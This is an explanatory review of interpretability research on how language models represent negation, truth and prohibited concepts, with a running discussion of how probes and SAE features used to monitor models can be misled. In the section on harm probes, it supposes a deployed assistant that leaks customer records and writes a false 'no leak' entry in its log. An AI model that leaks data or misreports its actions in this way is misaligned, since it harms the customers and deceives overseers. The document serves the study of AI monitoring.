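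Yoon and colleagues then traced the successful cases, mainly in Gemma 3-12B. They replaced the information flowing along one path at a time with information from the original question, and measured how far this moved the model's preference back towards the original answer. Replacing the direct path from "not" to the last position moved it only 1.3 per cent of the way. The paths that mattered went from "not" to the words that specify the kind of answer, "the capital of", at layers 8 to 11 (15.1 per cent), and then from those words to the last position at layers 22 to 25 (21.9 per cent).

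Negation shifts the residual stream at the last position in nearly the same direction whatever the question is about. At layer 22, the average cosine similarity between the shift for one question and the mean shift was 0.853. Yoon and colleagues call this mean shift the negation signal. When they steered the negated run against the signal at layer 25, the model returned to its original answer, such as "Madrid", in up to 48.6 per cent of cases.

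Removal had less effect in other models. At a layer fixed in advance, it raised the share of original answers from 13.8 to 40.1 per cent in Gemma 3-4B, from 1.1 to 11.6 per cent in Qwen3.5-9B, and from 19.6 to 19.7 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. The layer fixed for Llama, layer 24, was a poor choice. Llama's preferences moved most when the researchers removed the signal at layer 13, next to the layer 14 that Zhou and colleagues had singled out. But when they tested layer 14 on two of the benchmarks, Llama returned to the original answer in only 21 per cent of cases. A single shared direction therefore carries much of the negation in the Gemma models but rather little of it in Qwen and Llama.

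### Weaker recall and a favourite substitute

Yoon and colleagues found three changes after the negation signal arrives. Some attention heads that normally fetch the answer from "Spain" attend less to that word. One head in layer 31 gave such words 36 per cent of its attention in the original questions and 9 per cent in the negated ones. Other heads attend more to "the capital of", which keeps the answer a city. A small set of MLP neurons favours a particular replacement, such as "Paris".

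Interventions support the idea that these parts compute "not Y". Resetting five of the heads and 256 of the neurons to the values they had without the "not" moved the model's preference 35 per cent of the way back towards the original answer, while resetting randomly chosen heads and neurons moved it about 2 per cent.

The replacement doesn't seem to depend much on what the model has to avoid. Within a category, negation pushed preferences in a similar direction even when the original answers differed, toward whatever the model most often outputs under negation. Similarly, a person who always said "Paris" when asked to name a city that isn't a given country's capital would be right for Spain but wrong for France.

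*How Language Models Process Negation* and this study both find that information about "not" goes first to the words it modifies and reaches the last position in the middle layers. Both also find that the network weakens one answer and strengthens another, and that models that fail have usually encoded the "not". A third study, *How Language Models Compute Negation* (2026), reports much the same route in Gemma-3 and Qwen3. It found that negation first merges with information about the relation and then passes to the last position, where the model attends less to the subject. It concludes that negation does not work like a switch that flips the answer at the last moment.

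Zhou and colleagues argue that the network builds a representation of "not Y" whose content comes from Y. For example, "not a gas" becomes "solid", and "not near the ocean" becomes "inland". Yoon and colleagues instead argue that the network keeps the category and moves towards a stock answer, largely regardless of what it has to exclude.

The questions probably account for some of this. The prompt "an animal that is not an amphibian" names the excluded concept, which has natural opposites. For "What is not the capital of Spain?", the model has to recall the excluded answer, and "not Madrid" has no natural opposite. The second reading could also explain the first study's examples, since "America" might just be a default answer to questions about places. One could check by asking for a country that is not in Asia and then for one that is not in America. If the attention outputs promoted "America"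 both times, they would be carrying a default answer and not a representation of "not Y".

It is also not entirely clear which mechanism dominates. When Yoon and colleagues doubled the effect of negation on the 256 neurons, the model's preference for the replacement over the original answer rose, almost entirely because the original answer became much less likely. The replacement also became slightly less likely. So neurons that the researchers describe as promoting a substitute can substantially suppress the original answer when the effect of negation on them is amplified.

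Zhou and colleagues attribute models' failures to a competing mechanism, while Yoon and colleagues attribute them to a correction that is too weak. In the failures, the share of the layer 31 head's attention on words like "Spain" still fell, but only from 38 to 17 per cent. Strengthening the changes in both heads and neurons cut Gemma 3-12B's repeated answers from 100 to 57.6 per cent in a set of known failures.

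These explanations are compatible. If the model favors "Madrid" by five points and the correction subtracts three, the failure can be described as a weak correction or a strong initial preference, and an intervention on either would help. Yoon and colleagues checked whether the heads they had identified supported the original answer more strongly when the model failed, and found no sign of this in any of the four models. The extra support must come from somewhere else, and the late attention heads from the earlier study are an obvious candidate.

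### Features for negation in general

Feature strengths in an ordinary SAE can't go below zero, so the SAE would need a separate feature to represent the "not". Several studies have found such features.

Tariq, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Logical Negation in Large Language Models*, looked for negation features in Gemma-2-27B using sentences made of invented words, so that the model couldn't rely on what it knew about real things. They found a small set of features at layer 10 that responded to "no", "never", "fail" and the prefix "un-", so the features seem to track the meaning of negation and not just one spelling of it. Intervening on these features could invert the model's logical state. Removing features in early layers weakened the later representations by about 40 per cent, which suggests that much of the information reaches later layers by other routes.

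Smaller models may have less machinery for negation. Tariq and colleagues report that GPT-2 Small scored close to chance on their logical tasks and relied on which words were present. In *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) studied the same model with 12,000 pairs of affirmed and negated sentences. By patching one attention head at a time, they traced its response to negation mostly to a few heads in layers 4 to 6, especially one in layer 4 and one in layer 5. Switching off the top heads changed the response in a consistent direction for five forms of negation, including "never" and "can't".

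The direction of the effect is hard to interpret because of how the study scores the model. The score compares the probability of the same target word after the affirmed and the negated sentence, and counts the model as failing if the word is less likely after the negated one. But "Paris" should be less likely after "The capital of France is not". By this score GPT-2 failed on every sentence about capitals and on 25 per cent of those about who drives what. On 360 more natural pairs, switching off the heads moved the average score in the opposite direction, though only from 0.762 to 0.755. The study is reasonable evidence that middle-layer heads in GPT-2 carry information about negation, but weak evidence about what they do with it.

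The most convincing negation features come from work on translation. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) asked models to translate short English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese sentences, such as "He is not happy with the price". While the model processed the sentence, they added or subtracted the direction of a single SAE feature. They counted this as a success only if the translation changed from affirmative to negative or vice versa, stayed in the right language and kept the rest of its content.

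One feature in Gemma-3-4B did this in at least 91 per cent of cases in every language, whether adding or removing negation. One in Qwen3.5-9B did so in at least 93 per cent. The best feature found in Llama-3.1-8B was less reliable, at 57 to 92 per cent. All three were chosen using English alone, but they also worked in four further languages and on longer sentences from a standard translation test.

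This is about as close as anyone has come to finding the "not" as a separate part. If one can remove the negation from "He is not happy with the price" and leave the rest of the meaning intact, the network must store the negation at least partly apart from the content. It also fits the small changes that Balogh measured in X-ray reports.

Nguyen and colleagues add a warning for anyone who wants to use such features for monitoring. Linear probes could detect whether a sentence was negated with perfect accuracy across a wide band of layers, but steering worked well only in a narrower one. Only a small fraction of the features that were more active on negated sentences could flip the translation, so for negation too, a feature's activity is a poor guide to its influence.

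The labels are also very general. Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues SAE features, labels one feature in layer 6 of GPT-2 Small "negations and negated actions". The words the feature promotes most include "otherwise", "necessarily" and "yet". An engineer who sees this feature next to "data leak" learns that the text negates something, but needs other evidence to tell whether it negates the leak.

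### What a list would show at each position

An SAE produces a separate list for every token and every layer, so the answer depends on where the engineer looks. For the amphibian prompt in a model like Llama-3.1-8B, these studies suggest roughly the following, although it is an inference from several models and not a measured list:

| Position | Layers | Likely contents |
|---|---|---|
| "not" | early | a general negation feature |
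| "amphibian" | from about 4 | the amphibian concept, with a separate negation signal |
| the last word, "a" | around 14 | a substitute such as "mammal", and perhaps less of anything to do with amphibians |
| the last word, "a" | about 17 to 25 | features for possible answers, competing with "frog" |

At "amphibian", the engineer would find the amphibian feature whether the prompt said "not" or "indeed", so that feature alone wouldn't distinguish the two prompts. Looking for a negation feature as well would give the engineer a good chance of telling them apart. At the last word, the engineer might find a different concept, such as "solid" or "inland". A list containing that concept wouldn't show that the prompt was about gases or the ocean, or that it contained a "not".

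The second of these effects may occur only in prompts that require an alternative. "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" requires the network to name another animal. "The contractor did not leak the customer records" needs no alternative to the leak, so there is less reason to expect a substitute concept, and the only relevant active features may be those for a leak and for negation. Instructions not to mention something are a separate case from both of these.

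Position matters even more when a text contains several concepts. For example, the engineer might compare "The contractor leaked the records but did not delete the backups" with "The contractor did not leak the records but deleted the backups". If the engineer pools the features from each whole sentence, both lists contain leaking, deleting and negation, so the engineer can't tell the sentences apart.

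Keeping the positions separate helps, but how much depends on the feature. The one Nguyen and colleagues found in Gemma-3-4B is active mainly on the word "not", so the engineer would still have to work out which verb the "not" applies to. The one in Llama-3.1-8B responds to tokens after the "not", which might be more useful, but in their English sentences it responded most often to the full stop.

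## How truth and polarity are stored together

A negation feature indicates that a text negates something, but not whether the text is true. Language models often represent truth as well. To find where, researchers train a probe on simple statements known to be true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France". They usually read the activation at the end of the sentence, because it can contain information from all the earlier words. If this truth probe is linear, researchers call the direction it learns a truth direction.

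*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) offers one explanation for why a model that only learns to predict text would have a truth direction. If true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones, then keeping track of truth helps a model predict what comes next. A one-layer toy model trained on text like this develops a truth direction.

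### Probes that got "not" backwards

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained truth probes on several topics and found that they worked fairly well on topics left out of the training. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt these probes for LLaMA-30b, an early Meta model, and tested them on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The probes were right 81 to 83 per cent of the time on ordinary scientific facts, depending on the layer, but only 37 to 41 per cent on negated ones, where guessing would give about 50. Adding the ordinary versions of the same facts to the training, along with negated statements about companies, raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53 to 60 per cent.

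Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned something that merely correlates with truth in the training statements. A probe that is right 37 per cent of the time would be right 63 per cent of the time with its answers reversed, so it was detecting something relevant but with the wrong sign.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) plotted LLaMA-2-13B's activations for statements about where cities are, with and without "not". At layer 6, the direction from false to true statements in one set was opposite to that in the other. The two directions were roughly at right angles a few layers later, and by layer 15 they pointed the same way. One interpretation is that early layers represent how closely two things are associated, while later layers represent whether the whole sentence is true. "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated in both "Beijing is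 in China" and "Beijing is not in China", though only the first is true.

Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the model uses the direction. They added the direction found from city statements to the activations for false statements about Spanish words. This moved LLaMA-2-13B's verdict 77 per cent of the way to the one it gives for true statements, or 85 per cent if the city statements included negated ones. However, a direction derived from merely probable text, which classified truth poorly, still moved the verdict 70 per cent of the way. They couldn't fully explain this, so the first two figures are weaker evidence for a truth direction than they appear.

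### One direction for the sentence and one for its core

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the reversals with a model that has two directions:

$$a = \mu + t\,G + t\,p\,P$$

Here $a$ is the activation and $\mu$ is the average activation for statements of the same topic and polarity. The number $t$ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. $G$ is a general truth direction, and $P$ is a direction whose relation to truth depends on polarity.

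Researchers often call $P$ the polarity direction, which is slightly misleading because $P$ doesn't indicate whether a sentence contains "not". The product $tp$ is +1 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". In simple sentences like these, the product gives the truth value the sentence would have without the "not", so $P$ represents whether the core of the sentence is true, and $G$ represents whether the whole sentence is true. Marks and Tegmark's "close association" would behave much like $P$.

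Suppose that $G$ and $P$ are at right angles and have lengths 1 and 2. If a researcher trains a probe only on affirmative statements, $t$ and $tp$ are always equal, and nothing in the training data distinguishes $G$ from $P$. The average true statement minus the average false one is $2(G + P)$, so the probe points along $G + P$. Its score for any statement is the dot product of $G + P$ with $a - \mu$:

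| Statement | $t$ | $p$ | $a - \mu$ | Score along $G + P$ | Score along $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | +1 | +1 | $G + P$ | 1 + 4 = 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Poland. | −1 | +1 | $-G - P$ | −1 − 4 = −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Poland. | +1 | −1 | $G - P$ | 1 − 4 = −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France. | −1 | −1 | $-G + P$ | −1 + 4 = 3 | −1 |

The probe gets both affirmative statements right and both negated ones wrong. In general, if the directions are at right angles, a true negated statement scores $|G|^2 - |P|^2$. The probe therefore gets negated statements wrong when $P$ is longer, gets them right when $G$ is longer, and does no better than chance on them when the two lengths are equal.

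Training on both polarities fixes this. The true statements now average to $G$, because $G + P$ and $G - P$ are equally common, and the false ones average to $-G$. The difference is $2G$, and a probe along $G$ classifies all four statements correctly, as the last column shows. But the new probe puts true and false affirmative statements only 2 apart, measured along a direction of length one, while the old probe put them about 4.5 apart. With the same amount of noise in both directions, the new probe would make more mistakes on affirmative statements.

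Bürger and colleagues found this two-dimensional structure in models from several families, including Gemma-7B and LLaMA3-8B. Their detector based on it, TTPD, classified simple statements with 94 per cent accuracy. In more realistic scenarios, it detected 95 per cent of lies, compared with 79 per cent for an ordinary linear probe.

### How well the model fits

Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, reports an almost complete reversal in the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B. A probe's AUC is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect reversal gives 0. A direction learned from affirmative statements had an AUC of 0.981 on other affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction $G$ reached 0.954 on the negated statements.

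One direction separates true from false affirmative statements, and another separates true from false negated statements. Their cosine similarity was −0.415, compared with −0.6 in the worked example. If the two directions are equally long, −0.415 means that $P$ was about 1.6 times as long as $G$.

Vicidomini then looked for the strongest pattern in the differences between true and false statements, using unlabelled pairs of both polarities. This pattern aligned closely with $P$ (cosine 0.959) and only weakly with $G$ (0.157), as the two-direction model predicts whenever $P$ is longer than $G$. An unlabelled search for the strongest pattern can therefore find the direction for whether a sentence's core is true instead of the one for whether the whole sentence is true.

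The general direction also works in larger models. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted one in Qwen3-32B that ranked every true statement above every false one, in both polarities. In 15 adapted versions of the model, its AUC on new statements ranged from 0.94 to 1.00. But when the threshold was set so that only 1 per cent of false statements passed, it typically recognised only half of the true ones, so a monitor can miss many true statements even when its AUC is close to 1.

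The two-direction model is still a simplification. It treats falsehood as the exact opposite of truth, but *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on average across 16 models, the directions for "is true" and "is false" are not fully opposed. In an online discussion of *Truth is Universal*, Bürger also conceded that $G$ might be a combination of other features, which could stop varying together on unfamiliar kinds of text.

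### Which models carry truth across negation

The model doesn't specify how long $P$ is compared with $G$ in any given network. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this indirectly in eight Llama models. They trained each probe on affirmative statements about one of six topics (animals, cities, chemical symbols, scientific facts, inventors and Spanish words) and tested it on negated statements about the same topic.

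| Model | Topics on which the probes carried over |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 of 6 |

Bao and colleagues argue that the language model, not the probe, caused the problem in the earlier work. More capable models did better, and in those models the choice among four kinds of probe made almost no difference. They also checked that the probes weren't creating the truth direction themselves. Probes on Llama-3.1-8B with randomised weights had AUCs between 0.50 and 0.58 on affirmative statements about animals, compared with 1.0 on the trained model.

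The two-direction model suggests that both sides are partly right. A probe trained only on affirmative statements can't learn to separate $G$ from $P$, and how much harm this does depends on the language model. The standard for success was also low, since a probe passed with any AUC above 0.5, even if it got many negated statements wrong.

Probes trained on simple statements of both polarities did carry over to some other changes of form. For Llama-3.1-8B, they also worked on pairs of statements joined by "and" or by "or", though they did less well with "or" on three of the topics. They also helped somewhat in identifying which of the model's own answers to trivia questions were right. About 55 per cent of all the answers were right, compared with 64 per cent of those that a probe accepted.

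### The same model at different depths

Bao and colleagues read each model at one layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, read four Llama and Gemma models at every layer and found that the results depend heavily on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on affirmative statements about cities classified new ones almost perfectly from layer 4 onward. From layer 4 to layer 10, it nearly always scored false negated statements above true ones, with an AUC close to 0. In the middle layers, it became accurate on negated statements too.

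They also measured how much of the variation due to truth each direction accounts for. At layer 7, $P$ accounted for about 38 per cent and $G$ for about 10 per cent. These shares are proportional to the square of a direction's length, so $P$ was roughly twice as long as $G$, as in the worked example. At layer 12 each accounted for about 33 per cent, and by layer 16 $G$ accounted for more than $P$, whose share was shrinking. This shift is consistent with the base version of the model, where attention brings information about "not" to the end of a prompt at around layer 14.

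Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage in the computation. Bürger and colleagues had analysed layer 12, where the two directions happen to be equally strong. Bao and colleagues read Llama-3.1-8B at the same layer, so small differences between topics could have decided whether a probe carried over or reversed. A result of four topics out of six is about what one might expect when the two directions are nearly equal in strength, and the same model might have done better a few layers later.

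Depth can't be the whole explanation, though. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes read LLaMA-30b from layer 52 of 60 onwards and still did worse than chance on negated facts. Their older model, more complex kind of probe or different choice of token might explain this.

### Harder tasks and added instructions

A truth probe that works on negated statements may still fail on other kinds of statements. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, later-layer probes trained on statements about cities also worked on negated statements and on statements joined by "and", but not on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. A probe trained on lists of two cities reached an AUC of only 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained on the lists of five reached 0.82, so the activations did contain the information, but in a different direction. Probes coped with sums that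 had one operation but did much worse with two or three.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that models represent truth at several levels of generality, with boundaries between empirical, logical and fictional truth. This would explain why some probes generalize widely and others don't. In any case, a probe's failure to generalize doesn't prove that the model has no general truth direction. In the worked example, the model has a general direction $G$, but the affirmative probe fails because it isn't aligned with it.

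Instructions in the prompt also change the truth direction. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, the truth directions for simple facts were nearly at right angles to the ones from bare statements. The instruction also made some probes more general. A probe trained on sums with two operations generalized only weakly to simple facts without the instruction, but reached an average AUC of 0.96 on them with it. Meaningless words before the statement also turned the direction, though less, and did not make the probes more general.

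Earlier text can have a similar effect. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) put affirmed or negated premises before a statement and found that the probes' outputs changed with the premises, but also with irrelevant information. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) compared truth directions with and without context in four models. The directions were roughly at right angles in the early layers and converged in the middle ones. An engineer who trains a probe on sentences without context therefore has to check it again on the long emails and instructions that a deployed assistant reads.

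### What this means for a harm probe

A probe for data leaks can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the engineer trains it to distinguish sentences such as "The contractor leaked the records" from sentences on other subjects, and all the sentences are affirmative. Every training sentence about a leak also reports that one happened, so the probe can't learn whether it is meant to detect the subject or the report.

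Suppose the network has two perpendicular directions, $C$ for the topic of leaks and $Q$ for whether the leak happened. Relative to unrelated sentences, an affirmed leak sits at $C + Q$ and a denied leak at $C - Q$. The probe again points along the sum. If $C$ has length 2 and $Q$ has length 1, an affirmed leak scores 5 and a denied leak scores 3, so with a threshold halfway between 0 and 5 the probe flags both. If the lengths are swapped, the affirmed leak still scores 5 but the denied leak scores −3, so the probe flags only the affirmed leak. The training scores are identical in the two cases, and the engineer would call either probe a leak probe.

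The remedy, for concept vectors as well as probes, is to include denied leaks in the training data and decide how to treat them. If the engineer labels them as examples of the concept, the probe learns the topic. If the engineer instead subtracts their representations from those of affirmed leaks, the topic cancels out and only $2Q$ remains.

There is some evidence that this problem affects probes for harmful content. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, trained probes on pairs of harmful and safe statements in 16 models. Some pairs differed only by a "not" (for example, one sentence calls a group inferior and the other denies it), so a probe could separate them just by detecting the extra word. The researchers then replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In models that had represented the harmful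 and safe statements consistently, the scores got worse, as they should if the probe depends on what "not" means. In other models the scores didn't get worse, which suggests that the probe was responding to little more than the inserted word.

### Truth is not a goal

Research on truth shows that a concept and its polarity can share activations in a way that misleads a probe, and that varying the polarity can separate them. This does not establish that a model's goals work the same way, with one direction for leaks and another for wanting them, because whether a sentence is true is a different question from whether a system wants what the sentence describes.

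"Sending this file will leak customer records" is true for both email assistants, so a perfect truth probe would give it a high score in both networks. Researchers can also look up facts such as where Paris is, but they have no list of what a suspect assistant wants. Experimenters can partly get around this by deliberately varying a goal's polarity.

Lie detection is a little more relevant to the assistants' behaviour. If the leaking assistant writes "there was no leak" in its log, a good probe might flag the sentence as false, giving the engineer a reason to investigate. But the protecting assistant might also write something false, such as a misleading answer to a thief who asks where the records are, and the leaking assistant could send the file without making any false statement. Marks and Tegmark explicitly exclude deception from their definition of truth. They also exclude compliance,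 since a model that obeys a request for a wrong answer also produces a false sentence.

Prohibitions don't fit the two-direction model. "Do not reveal customer records" has negative polarity, so $p$ is −1, but it is neither true nor false, so $t$ has no value.

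## What happens inside a model told not to think about something

Researchers can measure how strongly a model represents a forbidden concept and compare this with its strength under the opposite instruction. This can show what the prohibition does to the concept, which a truth probe can't. The comparison is cleanest when the prohibition is on a thought instead of an action, because the model can then write exactly the same text under both instructions.

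Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, ran this test on Anthropic's Claude models. Each prompt contained a sentence to copy, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and an instruction about an unrelated word, either "Think about aquariums while you write the sentence" or "Don't think about aquariums while you write the sentence". Lindsey measured the concept only on the copied tokens, which are identical in both cases, so any difference in the activations has to come from the instruction.

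The strength of the concept at layer $\ell$ is the cosine similarity between the activation $h_{\ell,t}$ and a concept vector $v_\ell$, averaged over the $T$ copied tokens:

$$S_\ell = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \cos(h_{\ell,t},\, v_\ell)$$

Lindsey made vectors for 50 words in this way, using "Tell me about" prompts, and compared some of the readings with those for a list of unrelated words.

### Weaker, but not reversed

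About two thirds of the way through Claude Opus 4.1's layers, the aquarium concept was strong on some tokens of the copied sentence when the model was told to think about aquariums, and only slightly above zero when it was told not to. Results varied a lot between words and sentences, and the concept often spiked on particular tokens. But Lindsey found that, on average, the concept was stronger under the "think" instruction in every model, and in most models it stayed somewhat above the baseline even under "don't think".

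The gap between the two instructions appeared in the second half of the layers and shrank towards the end. In newer models such as Opus 4.1, the concept was back at the baseline by the final layer, so it had practically no effect on the next word. In the older Claude 3 models, it was still above the baseline at the final layer.

Telling the model "don't think" produced a small positive cosine. The cosine should have been negative if the network stored avoidance as the opposite of a concept, so the instruction seems to weaken the concept without reversing it.

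Lindsey also tried prompts that contained no direct instruction, and prompts that merely mentioned the word in a positive or negative way:

| Pair of prompts | Gap in Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|
| "Think about aquariums" / "Don't think about aquariums" | clear |
| "If you think about aquariums, you will be rewarded" / "punished" | very similar |
| "If I think about aquariums, you will be rewarded" / "punished" | much weaker or absent |
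| "I often think about aquariums" / "I don't often think about aquariums" | much weaker or absent |
| "There is such a thing as aquariums" / "There is no such thing as aquariums" | much weaker or absent |

The second and third rows differ by one word, so a promise of reward near the word "aquariums" does not strengthen the concept unless the reward depends on what the model itself thinks about. The last row is relevant to research on negation because "no" completely changes the sentence's meaning but has little effect on how strongly the model represents aquariums afterwards.

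### What remains when nobody mentions the word

Lindsey's "don't think" prompt contains the word "aquariums", so it can't show how strong the concept would have been if the prompt hadn't mentioned it. In July 2026, one researcher repeated the experiment on Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, and added a third prompt that asked for the sentence without mentioning the word.

The gap between "think" and "don't think" appeared again from about layer 30 of 62 onwards, although it was small compared with the spread among unrelated words. But "don't think" differed from no mention at all by at most a tenth of the rise that "think" produced.

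Other tools gave clearer results. The researcher tested eight concepts and 16 sentences using a natural language autoencoder, a trained decoder that describes an activation in prose. A language model then scored how clearly each description referred to the concept, from 0 to 100.

| Score | "Think" | "Don't think" | Word never mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 54.4 | 1.2 | 0.04 |
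| Average of the highest score in each copy | 91.4 | 10.3 | 0.2 |

When the model copied a sentence about a sunset while thinking about blood, the decoder described one activation as a literary meditation on blood and mortality. Under the other two prompts, the decoder described the activation at the same token as part of a sentence-completion exercise.

SAE features showed the same pattern as the decoder. The researcher picked up to five features for each concept at each of four layers, such as one labeled "blood and associated medical terms". These features were active under "think" and almost never under "don't think". This evidence is weaker than the decoder scores because the researcher checked only a few of the selected features by hand and gave no summary figures.

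An engineer who read the feature list while the model was copying would therefore find nothing about blood, even though the model had just been told not to think about it. This is consistent with the argument that selective avoidance requires detection, because a sentence about a sunset gives the model nothing to detect.

In four of the 2,500 "don't think" trials, the sentence to be copied already contained the forbidden concept. Instead of copying "Fresh bread was baking in the oven", the model wrote "Warm material was progressing within the heated compartment". It could hardly have done this without detecting the bread. The researcher excluded these trials because the copies weren't exact, so nobody knows whether the bread features were active, but it would be surprising if they weren't.

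The same rule removed 712 of the "think" trials, mostly because the model had worked the concept into its sentence. The concept was plausibly strongest in those trials, so the remaining ones may understate the effect of "think".

### More models, and pictures

A second replication in July 2026 covered 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Tulu 3 families, ranging from 0.3 to 235 billion parameters. The gap appeared in every model, generally in the second half of the layers. "Don't think" left the concept near the level of unrelated words, though often slightly above it. Promises of reward or punishment produced a somewhat smaller gap than direct instructions, and mere mentions produced a much smaller one.

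Lindsey found larger gaps in older and less capable Claude models. The second replication divided each gap by its ordinary variation between sentences and found no clear trend with model size in the Qwen or Gemma families.

Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, tested 25 open models with up to 744 billion parameters, and included a baseline with no instruction. They used the projection onto the concept vector, which takes account of the activation's length as well as its direction:

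$$h \cdot \hat{v} = \lVert h \rVert \cos(h, v)$$

*Measuring Activation Control in LLMs*, the researchers' own post about their study, reports that every model could strengthen a concept when the prompt asked for it. In most models, "do not think" brought the concept down to about the level it had with no instruction. In some, the concept remained weakly present, mainly at punctuation marks and words such as "the". Almost none pushed it below the baseline. This is the best evidence that "don't think" produces less of a concept rather than its opposite, because the study covers seven model families and uses a suitable baseline.

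Models that process images behave in much the same way. In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), a model wrote "This is a photo of a" followed by the name of the object in a picture, while the prompt told it either to imagine some other object or not to think about it. In layers 37 to 61, 95 to 99 per cent of the concepts named in the instruction were stronger when the model was told to imagine them than when it was told not to think about them. Among concepts the prompt didn't mention, 35 to 59 per cent were stronger under the instruction to imagine, about what one would expect if the instruction didn't affect them.

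### "Ignore" works better than "don't think" in Claude

*Verbalizable Representations* used the Jacobian lens on newer Claude models. The lens lists the words an activation would, on average, make a model more likely to say. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied a sentence about a painting while concentrating on citrus fruits. In the middle of the word "crookedly", "orange" was first on the lens's list at a range of layers, and words such as "imagine" and "thinking" also appeared.

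The researchers then ran many such trials in which the target was either a member of a category or the answer to a small sum. They counted a trial as positive if the target came first in the lens's list at any layer for any copied token. With no instruction, almost no trials were positive. Under "focus" prompts, such as "concentrate on X while you write", a substantial share were positive, and the share was higher in larger models. Under "ignore" prompts, such as "X is irrelevant to this task", the share was much lower but not zero.

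An appendix separates these results by phrasing, with five to eight phrasings of each instruction. It also adds prompts that merely mention the target and prompts that forbid the thought. For both kinds of target, the order was roughly this:

$$0 \approx \text{no mention} < \text{ignore} < \text{don't think} \approx \text{mention} \lesssim \text{focus}$$

Just mentioning the target brought it to the top of the list in most trials, and telling the model to focus on it added only a little. Telling the model not to think about the target made almost no difference compared with mentioning it. Calling the target irrelevant brought it well below the level of a mention in every model.

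A third task, silently counting the characters in each line of a text, depended even more on wording. In Claude Opus 4.5, between 14 and 56 per cent of the numbers at the top of the lens's list matched the true width, depending on the prompt's wording. The phrasings included direct requests to count characters and vaguer ones about the "column number". An average over phrasings can therefore hide a fourfold difference.

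In a separate test with 40 concepts, the target concept reached the top five at some copied token in nearly every trial, whether the model was told to think about it or not to think about it. Words expressing failure, such as "damn", appeared only when the model was told not to think about the concept.

The researchers call this a "white bear" effect, after the finding that people told not to think of a white bear think of it more often than people who get no instruction. The comparison holds only in that weak sense, because telling the model not to think of the concept left it stronger than no mention would have, but not clearly stronger than a plain mention. Ramnauth and Scassellati also found no consistent sign of the stronger effect when they told models to keep a topic out of their writing.

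### Why the remainders differ

The studies agree that "think" strengthens a concept. They disagree about how much of it "don't think" leaves behind:

| Study | Models | Tool | Left under "don't think" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude 3 to Opus 4.1 | concept vector | a little, in most models |
| First replication | Gemma 3 27B | concept vector, SAE, decoder | almost nothing |
| Second replication | 14 open models | concept vector | near the baseline, often slightly above |
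| Kowalski and colleagues | 25 open models | concept vector | little or nothing in most |
| Kowalski and colleagues | 13 open models | Jacobian lens | found in under 10 per cent of trials in 11 models |
| *Verbalizable Representations* | Claude 4.5 models | Jacobian lens | about as much as after a mention |

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. A reading above the level of unrelated words might mean that the prohibition backfired, or only that the prompt contained the word. Comparison with a prompt that lacks the word shows the whole remainder, and comparison with a prompt that mentions the word without any instruction shows how much of it the prohibition causes. Of these studies, only *Verbalizable Representations* reports both baselines for "don't think", and its results suggest that the mention accounts for nearly all of the remainder in Claude.

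The results also depend on how appearances of the concept are counted. Lindsey's comparison across models averages over tokens, so a concept that spikes on one token and is absent from the rest gets a low score. *Verbalizable Representations* counts the same spike as a full success, and a ten-token sentence with 25 recorded layers has 250 places where one could occur. Chance can't explain the successes, because they almost never happened without an instruction, but this method makes brief appearances look like strong ones. The decoder scores for Gemma show a similar gap between average and peak on a smaller scale. Under "don't think", the average score was 1.2, while the average of the highest scores was 10.3.

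The tools may also read different parts of the activation. The Jacobian lens can express only a small part of a typical concept vector, and instructions seem to act mostly on that part. When *Verbalizable Representations* told a model to imagine that some JavaScript code was Python, "python" rose in the lens by several standard deviations. The researchers also built a probe for the code's actual language and removed the part of the probe that the lens reads. The instruction barely moved this probe, though real Python code did. They found the same pattern for verb tense, part of speech and capital letters. This could explain why the effect of "think" looks small in Gemma's concept vectors and very large in the decoder's descriptions.

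None of this fully explains the contrast between the two studies that used the Jacobian lens. Kowalski and colleagues counted a concept if it was among the top ten words, which is more lenient than requiring first place, but they looked at only one layer for each concept, which is stricter. Under "think" they found the concept in 76 to 99 per cent of trials in nine of the 13 models, so the lens does work on most of them. Claude therefore probably keeps more of a forbidden concept than most open models do. To settle this, someone would have to use the same prompts and counting rules on both, and only Anthropic has access to Claude's activations.

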